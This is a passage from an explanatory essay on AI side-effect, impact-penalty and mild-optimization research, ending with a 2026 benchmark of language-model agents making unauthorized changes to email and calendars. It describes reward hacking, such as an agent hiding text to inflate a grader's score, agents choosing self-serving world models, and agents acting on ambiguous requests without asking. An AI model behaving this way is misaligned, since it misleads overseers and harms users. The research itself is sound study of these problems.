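Their robot finds out after people have started using it. It first collects examples of side effects, either from people who approve, correct or demonstrate actions, or by exploring on its own. It then trains a model to predict the penalty in situations it hasn't yet seen, so that a complaint about one stretch of rug also counts for the next. Finally it makes a new plan that takes the predicted penalties into account:

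$$\min_{\pi} N(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\pi) \ge V^{*} - \delta$$

$N(\pi)$ is the expected side-effect penalty of plan $\pi$, $V(\pi)$ is its expected task reward, and $V^{*}$ is the most reward any plan could earn. The user chooses the "slack" $\delta$, the amount of task reward the robot may give up to avoid side effects.

As an invented example, suppose the robot needs 20 seconds to push the box straight across the rug, 24 to cut across one corner, and 200 to go all the way around. With no slack it goes straight across, with 5 seconds it crosses the corner, and it needs at least 180 seconds of slack to keep the rug clean. The user sets the slack in seconds and doesn't have to decide how many seconds a clean rug is worth. Setting the weight in an impact penalty requires that kind of decision, and the AUP experiments had shown how sensitive an agent can be to that weight.

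Saisubramanian and colleagues also proposed changing the surroundings instead of the robot. The robot shows a person examples of what it plans to do, and the person makes small changes that prevent the damage without getting in the robot's way, such as rolling up the rug. These changes can prevent even side effects that the robot could not have avoided by itself. Amazon had done something similar to help its warehouse robots work better, for example by covering skylights to reduce glare.

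Both methods put the task ahead of avoiding side effects, because the paper deals with side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. The robot may dirty several rugs before it learns to stop, which is acceptable because the harm is minor. These methods would be no use against an AI whose first serious side effect is irreversible.

Saisubramanian worked at Oregon State when the paper appeared in May 2022, just before Turner finished his doctorate there and left the subject, so the university still had a researcher studying side effects, though with a different approach. An earlier survey by the same three researchers, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), listed many open problems. For example, existing work covered one agent at a time, but when several agents work together, one might be able to undo another's damage.

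### Other people's abilities

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the agent itself can still do. In *Be Considerate* (2021), Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari, McIlraith and their group at the University of Toronto proposed that an agent should consider the future welfare of others and their ability to act. "Others" can include natural systems such as waterways, and the designer can give some individuals or groups more weight.

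If a robot moves the only key to a storeroom from a hook by the door into its own locked drawer, everyone else loses access. The robot can still open the storeroom and can put the key back at any time, so its own abilities hardly change and the older measures would record almost no impact. An agent that considers other people's abilities would count this loss against the action, but its designer has to give it some idea of who those people are and what they may want to do.

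In Australia, Vamplew, Foale, Dazeley and Bignold published a 2021 paper on low-impact agents in the journal *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. They worked in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which gives an agent separate scores for separate goals. Researchers in that field have their own reasons to study how an agent should trade one goal against another. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) cites the 2021 paper and covers the drawbacks of merging several scores into one.

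The Australian method was "potential-based", a term for rewards that depend on how much some score changes from one step to the next. A group at Oxford (Griffin, Skalse, Hammond and Abate) proposed a penalty of this form in 2022. As Naiff and Goel describe it, the penalty at each step is

$$\gamma\, d_{t+1} - d_t$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between the actual state and the baseline at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the usual discount on later steps. If the agent starts at the baseline, the discounted penalties over $T$ steps add up to

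$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\, d_{t+1} - d_t\big) = \gamma^T d_T$$

because each distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all but the last cancel out. Only the final state counts. If we ignore the discount, a robot that opens a door pays 1 and gets the 1 back when it closes the door, while a robot that breaks a vase pays 1 and never recovers it. This gives the robot a reason to close doors behind it, which the stepwise baseline failed to do. The weakness is that temporary harm costs nothing. A robot could lock someone in a room for an hour without penalty, as long as it let them out before the end.

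The same four researchers also worked on agents with ranked goals. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) proved that their algorithms learn to maximize one reward, and then a second without reducing the first. If the first reward measures safety and the second measures the task, the agent does the task only in ways that keep safety as high as possible. Saisubramanian and colleagues chose the opposite order, with the task first.

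### Different aims, overlapping audiences

The two sides were never completely separate. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research and Open Philanthropy, through CHAI, both funded Michigan's 2018 paper. Singh had presented the work in 2017, as *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, at a workshop called "Aligned Artificial Intelligence". The 2020 paper on future tasks by Krakovna and colleagues cites the Michigan paper, and Saisubramanian and colleagues discuss relative reachability, AUP and the Berkeley work.

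Their aims differed more. The Michigan and Massachusetts researchers wanted to help a user whose household or office robot makes a mess. The alignment researchers studied the same mess mainly as a small model of what a much more capable AI might do to the world. The Michigan and Massachusetts researchers published in venues such as the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* and the conferences IJCAI and AAAI. Researchers at DeepMind and Oregon State also published at major conferences, but much of the argument about whether their work mattered took place on LessWrong.

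This probably made it easier for the university groups to continue. A planning researcher can publish a good paper on side effects without believing it will prevent a catastrophe. Turner and Krakovna judged their work by whether it would prevent one, and by 2022 they thought it had largely failed.

The university papers are evidence that the topic was not intractable in general. Taylor had complained that nobody could say what would count as a solution to MIRI's problems, whereas Zhang and colleagues defined exactly what would count as a solution to theirs and proved that their method achieved it. But they assumed that the agent has a complete and correct model and that someone has listed every feature worth protecting. Saisubramanian and colleagues assumed that the harm is tolerable and shows up immediately after the action. These assumptions are reasonable for a robot that might damage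 a rug. Without them, most of the original difficulty returns, so the continued work doesn't resolve the objections to using impact measures in advanced AI.

### The 2023 review

Researchers also continued to study the original measures for a time. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, then at three Swiss institutions, reviewed which problems the existing penalties had solved and which remained. Lindner later joined Google DeepMind.

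Naiff and Goel published a review in March 2023, without listing an institution. They divided the problem into the baseline, the measure of impact, and the agent's model of the world. Researchers had mostly argued about the first two, but Naiff and Goel thought the third was just as important and that hardly anyone had studied it. An agent can only estimate its impact using its own model, so it has a reason to adopt one in which its actions look harmless. Even an honest agent may come to understand "impact" differently as it learns more.

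They also repeated Armstrong's argument against measuring impact without reference to human values. An AI might calculate that its work has very slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets in a billion years. Killing everyone would be a trivial change in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

Their suggestion was to learn from people what counts as a large impact. They expected this to be easier than learning what people value, because people who disagree about whether an invasion was justified will still agree that it was a major event. Where people disagree about impact too, the agent could use the highest estimate:

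$$d_{A,B} = \max(d_A, d_B)$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the impact that two people assign to an action. This is cautious, but adding more people can only raise the maximum. With a large enough population, someone will probably consider almost any action important, and the agent may again end up doing nothing.

For language models, Naiff and Goel proposed training a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact. They saw ChatGPT's refusals as a crude version of this, in which refusing is the equivalent of doing nothing. They warned that a model might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

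Their reference list includes the DeepMind papers, AUP, Armstrong's posts and the Oxford penalty, but nothing by the Michigan, Massachusetts, Toronto or Australian groups. Less than a year earlier, Saisubramanian and colleagues had published a method for learning side-effect penalties from human feedback. So even people still interested in the topic could miss most of the recent work on it.

### Aiming for a target

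Research on mild optimization also continued, in a rather different form. Jobst Heitzig and co-authors published *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), about agents that aim for a target instead of the highest possible score. The paper cites Amodei and colleagues as well as the Australian work on low impact.

Suppose one action produces 2 paperclips, another produces 10, and the target is an average of 4. If the agent takes the second action with probability $p$, it needs

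$$2(1-p) + 10p = 4$$

so $p = 0.25$. An agent that maximizes would always choose the 10. An agent that wants "at least 4" might do the same, which was the flaw in the paperclip threshold that Taylor and colleagues had considered. A target rules out overshooting on average.

Aiming for an average of 4 paperclips doesn't rule out dangerous actions. If producing 10 involves taking over a factory, this agent does so a quarter of the time. It could also reach the same average by choosing evenly between two harmless actions that produce 3 and 5. The target alone doesn't determine whether the agent's plan is safe, but several plans can usually meet it, so the designer can add other criteria for choosing among them.

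The survey *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists four mild optimization papers. Roland Pihlakas wrote three of them, one with Sruthi Kuriakose, and the fourth is Google DeepMind's work on myopic optimization. The list's reliance on one company team and one recurring author is another reason to doubt the survey's staffing estimate.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described the DeepMind method in *MONA* (2025). It deals with reward hacking that takes several steps, in which an agent does something now that lets it collect undeserved reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this by giving the earlier action credit for the later reward. MONA trains each action on

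$$r^{I} + r^{A}$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent gets no credit for what actually happens afterwards.

An agent writing a report for an automatic grader can spend its first step on research, or on hiding a string of text that will later make the grader award 10 extra points. Ordinary training credits the first step with those 10 points if the agent hides the text. Under MONA, the reward for that step depends only on the overseer's judgment of it, and an overseer who sees no use for a strange string will prefer the research. The agent can still cheat within a single step, but such tricks are easier to deal with.

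MONA has little in common with a quantilizer, because the agent still looks for the highest score at each step. It optimizes just as hard but not as far ahead, so it may miss good long-term plans that the overseer doesn't recognize.

Pihlakas's papers are about homeostasis, keeping something within a healthy range, as the body does with its temperature. An agent meant to store about 10 units of food would lose reward for holding 1,000, just as it would for holding none. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas says that actively avoiding "too much" is a stricter principle than mild optimization, and that the two only partly overlap. The other two papers are a set of gridworld benchmarks and a study in which language models behaved like runaway optimizers in simple tests. None of the four seems to develop Taylor's quantilizer.

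### Side effects of language-model agents

By 2026, software agents had started to cause side effects in real email accounts and calendars. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper from Macao Polytechnic University and three medical institutions in China and the Netherlands, measured how often this happens. The researchers gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes that the user has authorized, and any other change counts as "collateral damage":

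$$\text{damage} = W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

$W$ is the set of changes the agent made, and the $A$ terms are the changes the user authorized plus a few bookkeeping changes. The slash means "except for". If a user asks the agent to cancel one meeting and it cancels the whole weekly series, the other cancellations are damage.

The models caused damage in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. They did worst on ambiguous requests, such as forwarding Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when two emails fit the description. They had been instructed to ask in such cases, but they made a change without asking 38.8% of the time. On clear requests the rate was 8.4%. The rate also varied a lot among models that finished the tasks about equally well, from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

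Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also caused damage. That figure includes ambiguous tasks, whose goals the benchmark automatically counts as met. On the clear tasks alone, it was 4.1%. Every task also contains a deliberate trap, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary office work. Companies have released newer models since the tests.

Turner had suggested in 2024 that agents built on language models would rarely cause side effects out of ignorance of what people want. The results only partly support this. The models usually respected clear requests, but they often guessed when they should have asked. Telling three of the models to confirm before acting reduced the damage by 52–71%, but the share of completed tasks fell by 13–17 percentage points. Impact penalties had involved a similar trade-off between caution and usefulness.

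The paper shares the aim of the earlier research but doesn't build on it. Its 40 references don't include relative reachability, AUP, or even *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The researchers compare their benchmark with other tests of software agents, such as AppWorld, which also checks for unexpected changes. The most similar earlier work is the Michigan agent, which also treats anything without permission as forbidden, but the paper doesn't cite it either. Its funders were Chinese and Macanese science and medical research funds, which had no part in the earlier research.

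A list of permissions avoids the hardest questions about impact because it needs no baseline, auxiliary goals or penalty weight. But someone has to write a list for every task, and people don't always agree on what belongs there. Three outside annotators judged a sample of the agents' changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes but not on the rest of the sample, and the majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the 78. The measure also ignores severity, so an unnecessary comment on a support ticket counts the same as an email to the wrong customer.

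### New names for old aims

The topic's name had changed before. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues noted that others had discussed a version of the side effects problem as "low impact agents". Since then, researchers have written about impact regularizers, low-impact agency, limited optimization and collateral damage. A search for only "impact measures" will miss a lot of related work.

Some of this later work appears in the 2025 survey under other headings. The survey lists *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, by Ryan Carey and others, under AI control, which is about getting useful work from models that may be trying to cause harm. Carey was once on MIRI's list for the 2016 agenda. The survey's section on the safety of reinforcement learning includes a paper by Benjamin Plaut and others on asking for help when actions are irreversible, an idea close to Michigan's.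 The AI control section also includes a paper on a different subject by Griffin, who was first author on the Oxford penalty paper.

Searching for the old terms can also turn up unrelated work. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) is about what else changes in a model when developers edit or retrain it. One of its test cases is a model that was supposed to forget Harry Potter and nothing else. The side effects here are changes in the model itself, not changes an agent makes to its surroundings.

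The table shows how some of the later work on agents relates to the original measures.

| Work | Year | Approach | Relation to relative reachability and AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Be Considerate* | 2021 | Consider other people's welfare and abilities | Cites both, measures something else |
| Saisubramanian and colleagues | 2022 | Learn a penalty from feedback, or change the surroundings | Discusses both as alternatives |
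| Naiff and Goel | 2023 | Learn from people what counts as impact | Reviews both in detail |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | 2026 | Compare changes with a list of permissions | Cites neither |

The apparent neglect of side effects is therefore partly due to a change of name, since people still study how to stop agents from making changes nobody asked for. The new name doesn't explain why later researchers mostly discussed the formulas without developing them further. Mild optimization kept its name in the 2025 survey, but the papers listed under it pursue different ideas from the quantilizer.
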